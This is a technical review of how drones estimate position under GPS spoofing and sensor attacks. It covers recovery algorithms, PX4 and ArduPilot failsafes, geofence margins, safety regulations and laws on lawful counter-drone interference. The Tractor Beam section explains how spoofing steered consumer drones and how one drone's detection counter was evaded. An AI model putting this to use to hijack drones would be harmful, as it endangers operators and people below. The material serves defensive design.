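Visual-inertial odometry follows features from one picture to the next and combines their movement with the inertial readings. It works in places where simple optical flow does not, but it still drifts. In *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (2026), a racing team corrected the drift by recognising known landmarks with a single camera. The team tested the method in simulation and real flights and reached the final four out of 210 teams in a 2025 drone race. This is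 good evidence that the combination can cope with hard manoeuvres, but the team knows the positions of a racecourse's landmarks in advance, and a delivery drone would need an equally reliable map of its route.

Camera-based positioning can also be very accurate until the drone leaves the mapped area. In simulations by Park and Yoo, one such system tracked position to about 6 centimetres within a range of about 4 metres, but beyond that its estimate diverged. An operator should therefore measure accuracy over the actual route, at the planned height and speed, and find where the camera images stop matching the map.

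When a drone loses its camera image, it may help to fly back to where the camera last worked. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) presents software that makes a drone brake and briefly retrace its path during a blackout of several seconds. The maneuver added roughly 9 to 14 seconds to the flight. The method still needs physical flight tests, and a drone using it would need obstacle avoidance because it flies back while its position is uncertain.

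In the simpler method from *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025), the drone stops using GPS after an alarm, flies on a stereo camera and inertial sensors, and resumes using GPS once it is secure. The method treats those sensors as safer because they are inside the drone and less exposed to interference. But light and sound can also make them give false readings, so the autopilot has to keep checking them after the switch.

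Airspeed is mainly useful on fixed-wing drones, where PX4's filter can combine it with the latest wind estimate to extend dead reckoning. PX4 does not use airspeed on multicopters. The wind estimate may be wrong if the filter made it during the attack. If the filter recorded a false drift of 0.3 metres per second as wind, the position error grows by 18 metres every minute, so the autopilot should also restore the wind estimate from before the attack.

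### PX4's dead-reckoning mode and time limit

PX4's dead-reckoning mode lets a drone continue its mission when satellite data become unreliable, as long as it carries another source of speed or position. PX4 recommends the mode for flying under bridges, into buildings, and through jamming. Multicopters benefit more than aeroplanes because they can hover while the filter switches to another set of sensors.

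When the satellite signal returns and passes the filter's tests, PX4 combines it with the other measurements again. If the position estimate has drifted, the correction can make the drone move jerkily. For example, an 18-metre error could send the drone 18 metres sideways as soon as the true position comes back. The drone should be well clear of obstacles when the signal returns.

A separate time limit applies when no sensor is left to correct the drone's speed estimate. PX4 counts from the last reading it used from satellites, optical flow, airspeed, visual-inertial odometry or another source of global position. When the time runs out, it marks the position invalid and starts a failsafe. The operator can change the limit, which is stored in microseconds (5,000,000 for five seconds). In five seconds, the accelerometer error in the table adds 0.6 metres of position error, while a 1-degree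 tilt error adds 2 metres.

The timer measures only how long readings have been missing, so it does not start while the filter accepts false satellite positions. Optical flow can also keep resetting it throughout a long flight while the position error grows. On hovering aircraft, PX4 therefore also declares the position invalid when its estimated error exceeds a limit. This check depends on a realistic error estimate, and a successful spoofing attack can leave the estimate far too small.

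### Predicting what a sensor should read

The best-documented recovery methods come from 2020 to 2022, and the earliest replaces a distrusted sensor's readings with calculated ones. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (2020), Choi, Kate and colleagues built "software sensors" from recordings of normal flights. A model predicts how the vehicle will respond to its controls, then converts the prediction into the reading each sensor should give.

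1. On one real drone, the software compared predicted and actual readings over windows of 0.575 seconds.
2. At the start of each window, it reset the prediction to the real readings. It used the average error from the window before to correct for wind.
3. If the differences within a window added up to more than a threshold, it replaced the real reading with the prediction.
4. It returned to the real sensor after the difference had stayed below a lower threshold for a set number of checks.

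The drone recovered when the team falsified GPS and barometer readings together. When they falsified all three gyroscopes, it stayed stable for only about 3 seconds, even with help from the accelerometer and compass. The team intended the predictions to prevent an immediate crash and give the operator time to respond, not to replace the sensor for the rest of the flight. In simulation, wind above 27 miles per hour (12 metres per second) could cause errors larger than the alarm threshold even without an attack.

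The regular resets protect against drift in the model but let a slow attack through. At 0.3 metres per second, a false position moves only 17 centimetres within a window, and the next reset copies the error into the prediction.

*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the controller's output instead of the sensor reading. It uses an LSTM network, trained on attack-free flights, to predict what the ordinary flight controller would do. The network runs alongside the controller, and if their outputs differ by too much, about 18 degrees for most of the drones, the network takes over until the attack subsides. An ordinary controller overreacts to a steady false reading as though it were a gust, but the network's training makes it less sensitive to such readings.

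In simulation, PID-Piper completed 25 of 30 missions under attack without a crash. Software sensors completed 4, and 11 of their missions ended in a crash or a stall. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, so a drone could land on the wrong roof and still count as successful. Dash and colleagues attribute PID-Piper's failures to attacks near the end of the mission, when the network had too little time to correct the course. This is a serious weakness for deliveries, because errors matter most during landing.

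### Keeping the sensors that still work

Some recovery methods ignore all sensors after an alarm and steer from saved states alone. Dash and colleagues tested one such method by falsifying a drone's GPS and accelerometer readings during take-off and landing. The drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its destination. Its barometer and gyroscopes were still accurate, but the method did not use them.

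DeLorean first works out which sensors to remove. It compares successive estimates of position, speed, attitude and other quantities with limits learned from normal flights:

limit = median change + 3 × standard deviation

If a quantity exceeds its limit in two comparisons spanning four time steps, DeLorean marks as false the sensor that supplies it. It then calculates that sensor's quantities from saved states and a model of the vehicle, and keeps using live readings from the other sensors. In a flight similar to the one above, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during the take-off attack and landed at its destination.

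The team compared four methods in simulation. The table shows the share of missions that finished within 10 metres of the destination.

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Ignoring all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

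Identifying the false sensor clearly helps when most of the others are sound, but makes no difference when all five are false. PID-Piper's rate was 100 per cent when one sensor was attacked, compared with 83 per cent in its own paper, so these rates depend heavily on the attacks chosen.

On three real drones and a ground rover, DeLorean completed every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack and 80 per cent with all five. The 80 per cent figure is surprising because Choi and colleagues' drone stayed stable for only about 3 seconds without its gyroscopes. Short attacks might explain the difference, since Dash and colleagues assumed that an attacker could reach the vehicle only within 200 metres. They also added the sensor errors in software and left obstacles out of the missions. The figure needs an independent test with longer attacks before anyone relies on it.

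The diagnosis is also a second check on the alarm. In 20 simulated flights in wind with no attack, it wrongly identified a sensor as false in only one, while the other methods did so in three or four. But its rule is poorly suited to slow drifts. On one drone, the limits for a change in horizontal position were 3.4 and 5.1 metres, while the position in the slow-drift example changed by 6 centimetres between readings. In that case, the drone would have to use optical flow or a map to identify the false sensor.

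Later methods add rules about where the vehicle may go while it recovers. *SpecGuard* (2024) trains a recovery controller by trial and error and rewards it for staying within the mission's limits. In simulation, it recovered twice as often as five earlier methods and stayed within the limits five times as often. On real vehicles, it added 13.6 to 15.3 per cent to the processor load, about twice what DeLorean added.

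*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) compares recovery that uses no sensors with recovery that still uses the sound ones. Both versions reached the target area, but the one with sensor feedback landed in the middle of it. The planner had to choose safe target areas before the mission, so this approach does not adapt by itself to unexpected conditions.

### Calculating how long the drone has

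Recovery has to finish before the growing position error could put the drone into an obstacle or across a boundary. The autopilot can calculate this deadline with the equation used for the drift table.

Suppose the drone hovers 20 metres from a power line when the alarm sounds. Its position may already be off by 4 metres and its speed by 0.3 metres per second, and the accelerometer error is 0.05 metres per second squared. The time left is the value of t that solves

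4 + 0.3t + 0.025t² = 20

which is 20 seconds. From a clean starting estimate, the drone would have 28 seconds. If optical flow keeps the speed error to 0.15 metres per second, it has 107 seconds even with the initial 4-metre error. A descent from 30 metres at 1 metre per second takes 30 seconds, so on inertial sensors alone the drone could not be sure of landing clear of the line.

Cruising leaves much less time, because the drone also needs room to stop. PX4 gives the basic stopping distance as

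v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. At 15 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared, this is 37.5 metres. If a boundary is 100 metres ahead and the position may be off by 4 metres, the drone has to start braking within 3.8 seconds, allowing for drift while it stops. That is too short for an operator to diagnose the problem, so the autopilot should slow down first and continue checking afterwards.

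Such a calculation gives a recovery controller its deadline, but the deadline is only as reliable as the assumed errors. The designer should use the largest error that could have escaped detection, rather than the filter's own uncertainty estimate, and subtract the time the drone needs to change course.

### A simple controller in reserve

A complex controller, such as one with a learned network, may fly well even if no one can prove it is safe. In the Simplex arrangement, this controller flies the drone while a monitor checks its actions and a simpler, verified controller stands by to take over. Runtime assurance is the broader term for monitoring a system in use and switching to a safe alternative when necessary. In PID-Piper, by contrast, a learned network takes over from a simple controller.

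The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the drone safe. For a drone approaching a boundary, the complex controller may continue as long as

v × T + v² / 2a + e < D

Here T is the time until the next check, e is the largest possible position error and D is the estimated distance to the boundary. With a check every 0.1 seconds, a speed of 15 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared and an error of up to 2 metres, the switch happens when D falls to 41 metres. As with restoring trust in a sensor, switching back should require a larger margin and a period of stable flight.

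This protection fails if the monitor and both controllers use the same false position. Suppose spoofing makes the drone appear 50 metres further from the boundary than it is. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the drone appears to be 41 metres from the boundary, but the drone is then 9 metres past it. That controller brakes as designed and stops the drone about 47 metres past the boundary. The proof of the controller's safety is still correct, but it assumes a position error of no more than 2 metres, and here the error is 50.

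*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) considers every position and motion the drone could have if a limited number of its sensors were giving false readings. With five sensors and at most one under attack, it examines the five possible groups of four. If one group's readings place the drone 60 metres from the boundary and another's place it 30 metres away, it is safer to assume 30. This is more cautious than trusting the filter's single estimate, but it can restrict a drone that is in no danger.

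The method uses a simplified linear model, and the number of sensor groups grows quickly, reaching 15,504 for 20 sensors with up to five under attack. The method also requires that the remaining sensors can still determine the vehicle's state after any permitted number have failed. Two satellite receivers do not meet this requirement if one transmitter can deceive both. If the drone has no other source of position, the designer can still give the simple controller a task that doesn't need one, such as keeping the aircraft level and descending at a controlled rate using the gyroscopes, accelerometers and barometer.

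## Choosing whether to hold, return, land, continue or end the flight

A drone can make a level descent without knowing its position, but the wind affects where it lands. Landing in an empty field would lose little more than the delivery, while descending over a market could injure people who would have been safe if the drone had flown on for another twenty seconds. The right failsafe therefore depends on who is underneath as well as on which sensors still work.

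### What each action needs and whom it endangers

| Action | What it needs | Who or what is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A trusted position or a good enough backup, battery, and a route approved for flight without the operator | People along the rest of the route; other aircraft |
| Hold | A trusted position or ground speed, height, battery | People directly below, especially when the battery runs low |
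| Return | A trusted position, a correct home position, a clear path, battery for the whole way | People and obstacles along the way back |
| Land | Height, ground speed, clear ground | People directly below |
| Descend without position | Attitude and a controlled rate of descent | People anywhere downwind |
| End the flight | A working trigger, preferably a parachute | Anyone the drone could fall on; the drone itself |

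The autopilot can hold position, return, land, continue or end the flight without the command link if the operator has set this up before take-off. The operator needs the link to see what is happening and to choose a different action.

Holding can be unsafe because a hovering drone corrects any movement its estimate shows, even if the drone hasn't actually moved. The Texas team used this to move its drone. A hovering drone stays in place only if its position or speed comes from a sensor that the interference has not reached.

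Returning is the riskiest response to a false position because every step, including the decision to start back, depends on knowing where the drone is. PX4 can trigger a return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home. If the drone is 8 kilometres from home but a false position puts it 3 kilometres away, then at 15 metres per second the autopilot allows 200 seconds for a trip that takes 533, and the drone turns back more than five minutes too late. The operator should also keep a limit on battery charge, because it does not depend on position.

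A drone that descends without a position estimate can land far from where it began descending. Descending from 60 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes 40 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second can carry the drone 200 metres in that time. If the drone descends faster, it drifts less but hits the ground harder.

Ending the flight can mean stopping the motors or triggering what PX4 calls flight termination, which switches off the controllers and sets every output to a preset value, for example to release a parachute. Without a parachute, a drone falling from 60 metres can hit the ground at up to 34 metres per second. PX4 disables flight termination by default, so an operator who relies on it has to enable and test it.

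### PX4's order of severity

PX4 ranks its failsafe actions, from mildest to most severe, as warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors and terminate. When two faults trigger different actions, it takes the more severe one. For example, if the operator has set the drone to return when it loses the remote control connection and to land when it loses the ground station connection, it lands if it loses both.

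This ranking orders actions by how drastically they interrupt the flight, not by how dangerous they are. Landing always ranks above returning, even over a crowd, where returning is much safer if the drone's position can be trusted. An operator who sets "land" as the response to a fault should therefore consider what would happen if the drone landed at the worst point of its route, because a second, milder fault will not change the action.

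Before most failsafe actions, PX4 holds for a set number of seconds so the operator can notice the problem and override the failsafe by switching flight modes. Moving the control sticks during the hold does not override the failsafe. Five seconds is enough for an operator who already knows what to do, but the student pilots in the simulator experiment took 47 seconds on average to respond. The delay also adds risk if the drone is holding on a false position, because it can be moving the whole time.

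If an autonomous multicopter loses its position estimate altogether, PX4 works down a list:

1. It returns if it has a valid global position and a home position.
2. Otherwise it lands, if it has a valid local position, meaning one measured from a nearby starting point.
3. Otherwise it descends without controlling its horizontal position. In the development version for PX4 2.0, the operator can choose flight termination here instead, which suits a drone with a parachute.

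A fixed-wing drone at the last step first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case its position comes back.

The list works well when the satellite signal is missing, but a false signal still gives a position that PX4 counts as valid, so PX4 stops at step 1 and flies to the wrong place instead of home. Once a spoofing alarm is confirmed, the satellite data therefore has to be removed from the position estimate before the autopilot chooses an action. The drone then usually lands under control if it has a working flow camera, and descends if it doesn't.

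### Tractor Beam

The best evidence that an outsider can turn a failsafe against a drone is *Tractor Beam*, a South Korean study by Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) of how four consumer drones responded when GPS failed and when it came back. The researchers wanted a way to lead a hostile drone away from an airport or military base, because jamming it or bringing it down could leave any explosives it carried there.

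All four models stopped using GPS when they lost the signal and tried to stay where they were. They differed in what happened next.

| Model | When GPS came back | Test | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovered, using GPS again | 10 field trials | About 19° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovered, using GPS again | 10 field trials | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Resumed its route | 10 field trials | 10° |
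| 3DR Solo | Stayed in its failsafe until the pilot intervened | 15 simulated cases | Under 9° |

The first three models were vulnerable because they recovered automatically. Their failsafes treated lost GPS as a gap in reception, which drones often encounter between tall buildings, and ended as soon as the receiver had a position again. A counterfeit signal also gives the receiver a position, so interference could start the failsafe and then end it, leaving the drone relying on false data. The hovering drones corrected a drift that was not happening, and the Bebop corrected a deviation from its route.

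The Solo did not leave its failsafe by itself, so false satellite signals could not steer it once the failsafe had started. Its weakness was in the check that started the failsafe. The Solo compared its GPS velocity with the predicted velocity ten times a second. It added one to a count when they disagreed, subtracted one when they agreed, and started the failsafe when the count reached ten. In simulation, the team kept the disagreements brief enough that the count stayed below ten. A check that also limits how many brief disagreements it accepts in one flight would be harder to evade.

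The field trials are strong evidence because they used real aircraft and real radio signals, but they covered less than the paper's claim of control in any direction, because the team pushed each model in only one direction and already knew the Bebop's destination. For the Solo, the team changed the position data inside a simulator and transmitted nothing. A 19-degree error carries a drone about 33 metres to one side over 100 metres of flight, compared with 5 metres for a 3-degree error. Errors of this size are small enough for pushing a drone out of an area, but landing it on a chosen roof would take constant correction.

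Noh and colleagues also explain why designers made the failsafes so tolerant. Signal reflections in cities cause many false alarms, and a drone that abandoned its route at each one would rarely finish a flight. The staged response described earlier reduces this conflict between reacting to possible interference and completing the flight.

They suggest a traffic management system that compares each drone's track with its registered route and takes control in an emergency. This system needs an independent way to locate the drone, such as radar. Sharifi and colleagues describe Remote ID, which US authorities require, as a broadcast in which the drone reports its own position. If that position is false, the traffic system will receive the same error. Direct control from the ground would also need the same authentication as any other command.

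The models in the study are old, and it is hard to tell from their documentation how newer closed systems behave. The manuals for the DJI and Parrot models described the response to losing the remote-control signal but did not mention a response to losing GPS. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer what the drone does when a lost signal returns.

Open-source autopilots publish their failsafe rules. ArduPilot multicopters in automatic modes now land by default when the navigation filter fails its checks. Noh and colleagues did not find this response in any consumer drone. For fixed-wing aircraft, ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes an optional system. After three seconds without a GPS position, the aircraft switches to waypoints that the operator chose for this case, and it automatically resumes its mission when GPS returns. The operator can set how many GPS losses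 may occur before the aircraft stops resuming its mission.

### When a cleared fault should restore trust

If the operator has set PX4 to return or land when a satellite receiver fails or two receivers disagree, PX4 currently holds first. If the fault clears during the hold, it resumes the mission. Once the return or landing has started, it continues even if the fault clears.

It is sensible for a drone to resume its flight after a brief, harmless loss of signal. Its receiver may lose satellites for a few seconds as it passes under a bridge, and landing at every bridge would make the drone useless and put people at unnecessary risk.

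The same rule can end a failsafe too early during an attack. A receiver that has lost the real satellites may report a position again because it has picked up false signals. Two receivers that disagreed may agree again because one transmitter has captured both, so the fault clears even though the attack has succeeded. PX4's check cannot distinguish these cases from a genuine recovery because it only tests whether the receivers have positions and whether those positions agree.

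A better test is to compare the new satellite position with the drone's own estimate of its movement. During a ten-second outage at 15 metres per second, the drone covers 150 metres. If optical flow is accurate to 2 per cent, its estimate should be off by about 3 metres at the end. A satellite position with an ordinary error of 3 metres should then lie within about 6 metres of that estimate. The drone should not resume the mission if the two are 60 metres apart. A difference of 2 metres makes a sudden false jump unlikely, but a gradual attack could also begin that close, so the drift test has to keep running.

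| How the fault began and ended | A safer response |
|---|---|
| One receiver lost its position for a few seconds, and the new one fits the drone's own estimate | Resume, and keep checking for drift |
| All the satellites weakened together, then came back | Stay on backup navigation until a landmark confirms the position |
| Two receivers disagreed, then agreed | The same, because one transmitter may have captured both |
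| The position came back far from the estimate | Do not resume; compare both with a landmark, because either could be wrong |

A drone without a camera or another independent reference cannot do most of these checks. After any event other than the brief loss in the first row, it should treat its position as doubtful and let the operator decide whether to resume.

Once PX4 starts a return or landing, it finishes it, which prevents the drone from switching back and forth. When suspect satellite positions caused the alarm, this rule helps much less with a return than with a landing, because the drone flies home using those same positions. Landing is the better setting for this fault where the ground is likely to be clear.

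ArduPilot's limit on repeated losses is a useful precaution, but ArduPilot does not count a loss that comes less than 30 seconds after the previous one. An operator who expects interference should also limit the total time the drone may spend without a trusted position.

### Fences with two layers

PX4's ordinary geofence acts only once the drone has crossed it, so a drone that crosses at speed needs room to stop outside it. The development version for PX4 2.0 therefore adds an inner boundary, the contingency geofence, with a milder action. The drone might hold at the inner boundary and end its flight only if it still reaches the outer one.

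The gap between the two has to be at least the stopping distance, v²/2a. For a multicopter flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, this is

12² / (2 × 3) = 24 metres

PX4 advises adding distance to allow for the delay before the drone brakes fully, a tailwind and errors in the estimated position. Half a second of delay adds 6 metres and a position error adds 5, which increases the gap to 35 metres. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it needs a gap at least as large as the radius of its holding circle.

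The operator has to check this arithmetic because PX4 doesn't. If the gap is too wide for the area, PX4 treats the drone as outside the inner boundary everywhere. PX4 also doesn't check whether the alternative landing points lie inside the inner boundary, so a returning drone can trigger the fence on its way to one. The height limit has no inner layer.

Neither fence protects against a false position. Suppose the outer fence is 500 metres east of the depot, the inner one is at 465 metres, and spoofing makes the drone appear 80 metres west of where it is. The inner fence triggers when the reported distance is 465 metres and the true distance is 545. The drone brakes over 24 metres and stops 569 metres from the depot, 69 metres outside the outer fence. Its reported position is still 11 metres inside, so the outer fence never triggers. A third fence would not help, because a false position shifts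 every fence by the same amount.

If crossing the fence ends the flight, a false position could also bring down a drone that never left its area. Noh and colleagues cite a 2015 demonstration in which Huang and Yang made a DJI drone land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone. The inner boundary gives the autopilot a few seconds to compare the reported position with the camera images before the drone reaches a boundary that triggers an irreversible action.

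PX4 lets the operator choose whether the fence uses the navigation filter's estimate or the position straight from the GPS receiver. The estimate is better against spoofing because the autopilot can remove the satellite data from it and continue with other sensors. As the estimate's error grows, the fence should tighten by the same amount. The gap should also cover any error that could escape detection. With the cumulative-sum test described earlier, the undetected error could reach 47 metres after five minutes, so the gap would need to be 24 + 6 + 47 = 77 metres.

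### What regulators require

PX4 named its two fences after the zones in the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), which many countries use to approve complex drone flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's current version is in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The operator plans normal flight inside a volume called the flight geography. If the drone enters the surrounding contingency volume, it has to return or land safely under a planned contingency procedure. If it also leaves the contingency volume, emergency procedures apply, and it should come down within a strip of ground called the ground risk buffer.

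SORA defines a lost link as a loss of contact that leaves the remote pilot unable to intervene. It does not by itself count as a loss of control, a situation in which the outcome depends largely on luck or which no contingency procedure can handle. A drone that loses its link and follows its planned return is therefore in an abnormal state that the operator has prepared for. If its position data is false, the return can become a loss of control while every status report looks normal.

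The UK CAA's *COR*, the containment rules in the British aviation authority's version of SORA, sets out what the operator has to show.

| | Low containment | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the planned volume | No single failure likely in the drone's lifetime may cause it, or less than once in 1,000 flight hours | As for low | Not even a single failure that is unlikely to occur in the drone's lifetime may cause it, or less than once in 10,000 flight hours |
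| Once outside | Begin to end the flight at once | The same | The same |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No separate rule | No single failure may cause it | No single failure may cause it |

An independent flight termination system is one accepted way to meet the last requirement. In a consultation document on containment, the UK CAA classes this as an emergency measure rather than a contingency measure, so it cannot replace a planned return or landing.

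The default buffer is as wide as the planned volume is high. This is usually enough for a drone flying at 60 metres and 12 metres per second, which would fall for 3.5 seconds and travel about 42 metres forward. Under a parachute descending at 5 metres per second, the same drone would take 12 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres per second would carry it 96 metres. According to the UK guidance, the default may be too small for drones with parachutes and for fixed-wing drones.

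The required level of containment depends partly on the size of crowds within a kilometre of the planned volume. For drones up to a metre across and slower than 25 metres per second, at the two lowest of SORA's six assurance levels, EASA requires high containment if a nearby outdoor gathering may exceed 400,000 people and medium if it may have 40,000 to 400,000. Low containment is enough for smaller gatherings if the average population density is below 50,000 people per square kilometre. A village market would not raise the requirement, so an operator who wants to protect one has to do more than the rules require.

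SORA also excludes security from its scope, although national authorities may add their own requirements. The exclusion matters because a limit of one escape in 1,000 flight hours suits random faults, whereas an attacker can choose the time and place. The British rules partly close the gap by requiring applicants to consider outside hazards, including electromagnetic interference, that could defeat two supposedly independent systems at once. For example, interference with satellite signals could affect both the autopilot and a termination system that takes its position from the same signals.

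In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still requires most pilots to keep their drones in sight. Crassidis explains in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule* that a ten-kilometre delivery needs a waiver or another special authorisation. The proposed Part 108 would replace these individual waivers with a standard route to approval, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

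Under the proposal, operators would need FAA approval for the area they fly in, and would have to assess hazards before each flight and ensure good communications coverage, particularly for lost links. Flights would start from designated sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. These requirements are not yet binding. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review.

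### Choosing an action over a field and over a crowd

The table below is a starting point for a multicopter that, like the vaccine drone, has a downward camera, a list of approved landing sites and harmless cargo. An operator would have to adapt it to the aircraft and the conditions of the flight's approval.

| What has gone wrong | Over an empty field | Over a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Link lost, position trusted | Hold briefly, then return or continue as the approved plan specifies | Keep moving until clear of the crowd, then do the same |
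| Position doubted, link working | Slow down, drop the satellite data and hold on the camera; land if the doubt remains | Leave slowly towards open ground using the camera, with the operator's help, then land |
| Commands doubted, position trusted | Refuse the doubtful orders, keep the stored route and contact the operator another way; if that fails, land at an approved site | The same, but do not hold or land until clear of the crowd |
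| Several of these at once | Land while attitude and height are still reliable | Fly a short, straight course away from the crowd on backup navigation, then land |

When only the link is lost, the drone can still navigate, so it doesn't need to land immediately. If it landed every time, anyone with a jammer could choose where it came down. The link may also fail in only one direction. ArduPilot's plane failsafe monitors whether the aircraft receives the ground station's heartbeats, which can still arrive when the aircraft's own signals don't reach the ground. The operator's screen then shows a lost link while the drone continues its mission, so the operator should not assume that the failsafe has started.

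When a command is doubtful, the drone should change its flight as little as possible, because it can refuse an order and still fly safely. A sudden order to stop the motors over a crowd is especially suspect, but it could be the operator's genuine response to an emergency. The drone therefore needs a way to authenticate that order that still works when other orders are in doubt.

The crowd column relies on backup navigation, but leaving a crowd takes much less accuracy than finding a clinic. At 5 metres per second, a drone crosses 80 metres in 16 seconds. With the errors from the earlier power-line example (4 metres at the start, 0.3 metres per second in speed and 0.05 metres per second squared in acceleration), its position could be off by

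4 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.025 × 16² ≈ 15 metres

The drone would clear the crowd if it aimed at least 15 metres past the edge and the ground beyond was open. A tilt error of 1 degree would add about 22 metres of position error, so the drone should use its camera to measure speed whenever it can.

An operator can set ArduPilot's optional system for planes to crash the aircraft deliberately if it loses both GPS and contact with its ground station. ArduPilot's developers built the system for a competition whose rules put keeping the aircraft inside a defined area ahead of saving it. Crashing the aircraft makes sense over empty land next to busy airspace, but over a town it would endanger the people below and let anyone who can jam both signals bring the aircraft down. A drone over people should end its flight only if it can no longer fly under control, or if flying on would put more people at risk.

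The autopilot has to determine what is below the drone to use the right column. A map of populated areas is unreliable when the drone's position is in doubt, and a camera can miss people under trees or awnings. If neither is conclusive, the drone should assume people are below unless the whole route crosses open country. The operator can make all of these choices easier by planning a route that is never more than a few seconds' flight from open ground.

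## Lawful takeover and the operator's right to override

Some interference with drones is lawful. Police guarding a stadium may jam a drone's radio links or take over its command link, and the drone's instruments cannot distinguish this from an attack. Noh and colleagues proposed their GPS spoofing method as a way to lead hostile drones away from airports. A drone that resists every outside signal also resists the police, and one that refuses all commands after an alarm may lock out its owner.

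### Who may interfere in the United States

Jamming, spoofing or hacking a drone can break several federal laws, including those on satellite interference and computer fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). In 2018 Congress gave the justice and homeland security departments relief from these laws when they protect certain sites. The U.S. Code allows them to disrupt a threatening drone's control, take control of it or destroy it, among other actions. The military may take similar actions.

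The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended such powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. The justice and homeland security departments issued the detailed rules on 1 July 2026 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026). The rules cover equipment that jams command links, video or navigation signals, injects commands, or takes over the control signal. Their definition of this equipment does not mention satellite spoofing. Agencies may use only technologies on a federal list. Contractors have no powers under the rules, so a private airport guard could not rely on them to jam a drone.

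Before acting, an officer must judge that the drone poses a credible threat. The officer must use the least disruptive means that will work, and should first warn the drone's pilot if time and equipment allow. Officers may not interfere in a way that would endanger the public more than the drone does. Few local officers could use these powers at first, because the FBI's training centre had trained only 61, from 46 agencies, by 1 July.

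An officer may count ignored warnings and evasive manoeuvres as evidence of a threat. The last section recommended that a drone use backup navigation to fly away from a crowd when it detects possible spoofing, but from the ground its sudden turn could look like evasion. The operator therefore needs a phone number that the police can find quickly and someone to answer it.

Jamming also falls under radio law. *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*, a fact sheet from the US communications regulator, the FCC, states that officers acting under the new act do not break the ban on wilful radio interference. The wireless industry group CTIA has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone actions. CTIA argues that one ruling conflicts with the FCC's own interpretation of jamming, according to *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) by the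 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Who may interfere in Europe

In the European Union, each member state decides who may stop a drone and how. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) lists jammers, lasers, high-power microwaves, devices that catch drones, and takeover by hacking among the available means. It notes that the EU's border code allows civil counter-drone measures at land and sea borders, and also around airports where needed to prevent people from evading border controls.

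Under the plan, a phone company should be able to block a drone's SIM card or disconnect the drone from the 4G or 5G network at the authorities' request. The drone would then lose its command link without any jamming, so a steady noise level on the channel does not rule out deliberate interference.

In Germany, state police normally deal with civilian drones, while the federal police cover places such as airports and railways, according to a research paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. A Brandenburg state law (Landtag Brandenburg, 2026) lets police use technical means against a drone, its control unit or its control link, but only if averting the danger in another way would be hopeless or much harder.

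Germany extended its federal powers against drones twice in 2026. In February parliament let the armed forces intercept or shoot down drones in more situations, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). In July it passed a federal police law that DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) describes as strengthening drone defence. heise online's *Federal government* reports that the government wanted the federal police to be able to use electromagnetic pulses, radio jamming and GPS interference.

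In Britain, the police and some other agencies can already bring down drones. The government announced in February 2026 that the armed forces would gain the same power near military sites, according to Fakti.bg's *British Armed Forces to be given powers to shoot down drones* (2026).

A drone that crosses a European border can therefore be subject to different rules on each side. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, has called for a common framework on when and how authorities may intervene, The Brussels Times reports in *EU urged to bolster drone defences as threats to airspace rise*.

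### Whether a drone has to obey

None of these laws and plans appears to require a drone to recognise or obey an order from the authorities. The American rules place their duties on the agencies. The European Commission's planned changes concern identification, such as preventing a drone from taking off until someone has entered an operator number. The Commission is also studying geofencing, which would keep compliant drones from straying into sensitive areas by using a limit stored in the drone rather than an order from outside.

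British drones' digital "number plates" similarly tell police which drone is flying and where. The Department for Transport's *New digital number plates to help police crackdown on criminal drone use* (2026) describes a London trial that will let police read the plates from further away, but it does not mention sending commands to the drone.

Designers are therefore free to make a drone as hard to take over as they can. Message signing blocks injected commands and good navigation checks block spoofing, so police who need to stop a drone with both protections have to jam it, catch it or shoot it down. This may be more dangerous for people below than a controlled landing. A law-abiding operator can most easily avoid this by answering the warning and landing the drone.

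### Choosing whose orders to accept after an alarm

The table compares a complete lockout with four other ways to handle orders after an alarm. The comparison applies when the drone checks signatures and the thief has one working key.

| Design | What the stolen key allows | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all commands | Nothing during the lockout | The owner cannot divert the drone, even if a helicopter is landing at the clinic |
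| Obey any valid key | Full control, including a new route or stopping the motors | The owner keeps full control |
| Obey only safe commands | Ending the delivery and perhaps taking the cargo | The owner can hold or land the drone but cannot change its route |
| Require two approvals | Nothing without the second key | The owner keeps full control if the second person answers in time |
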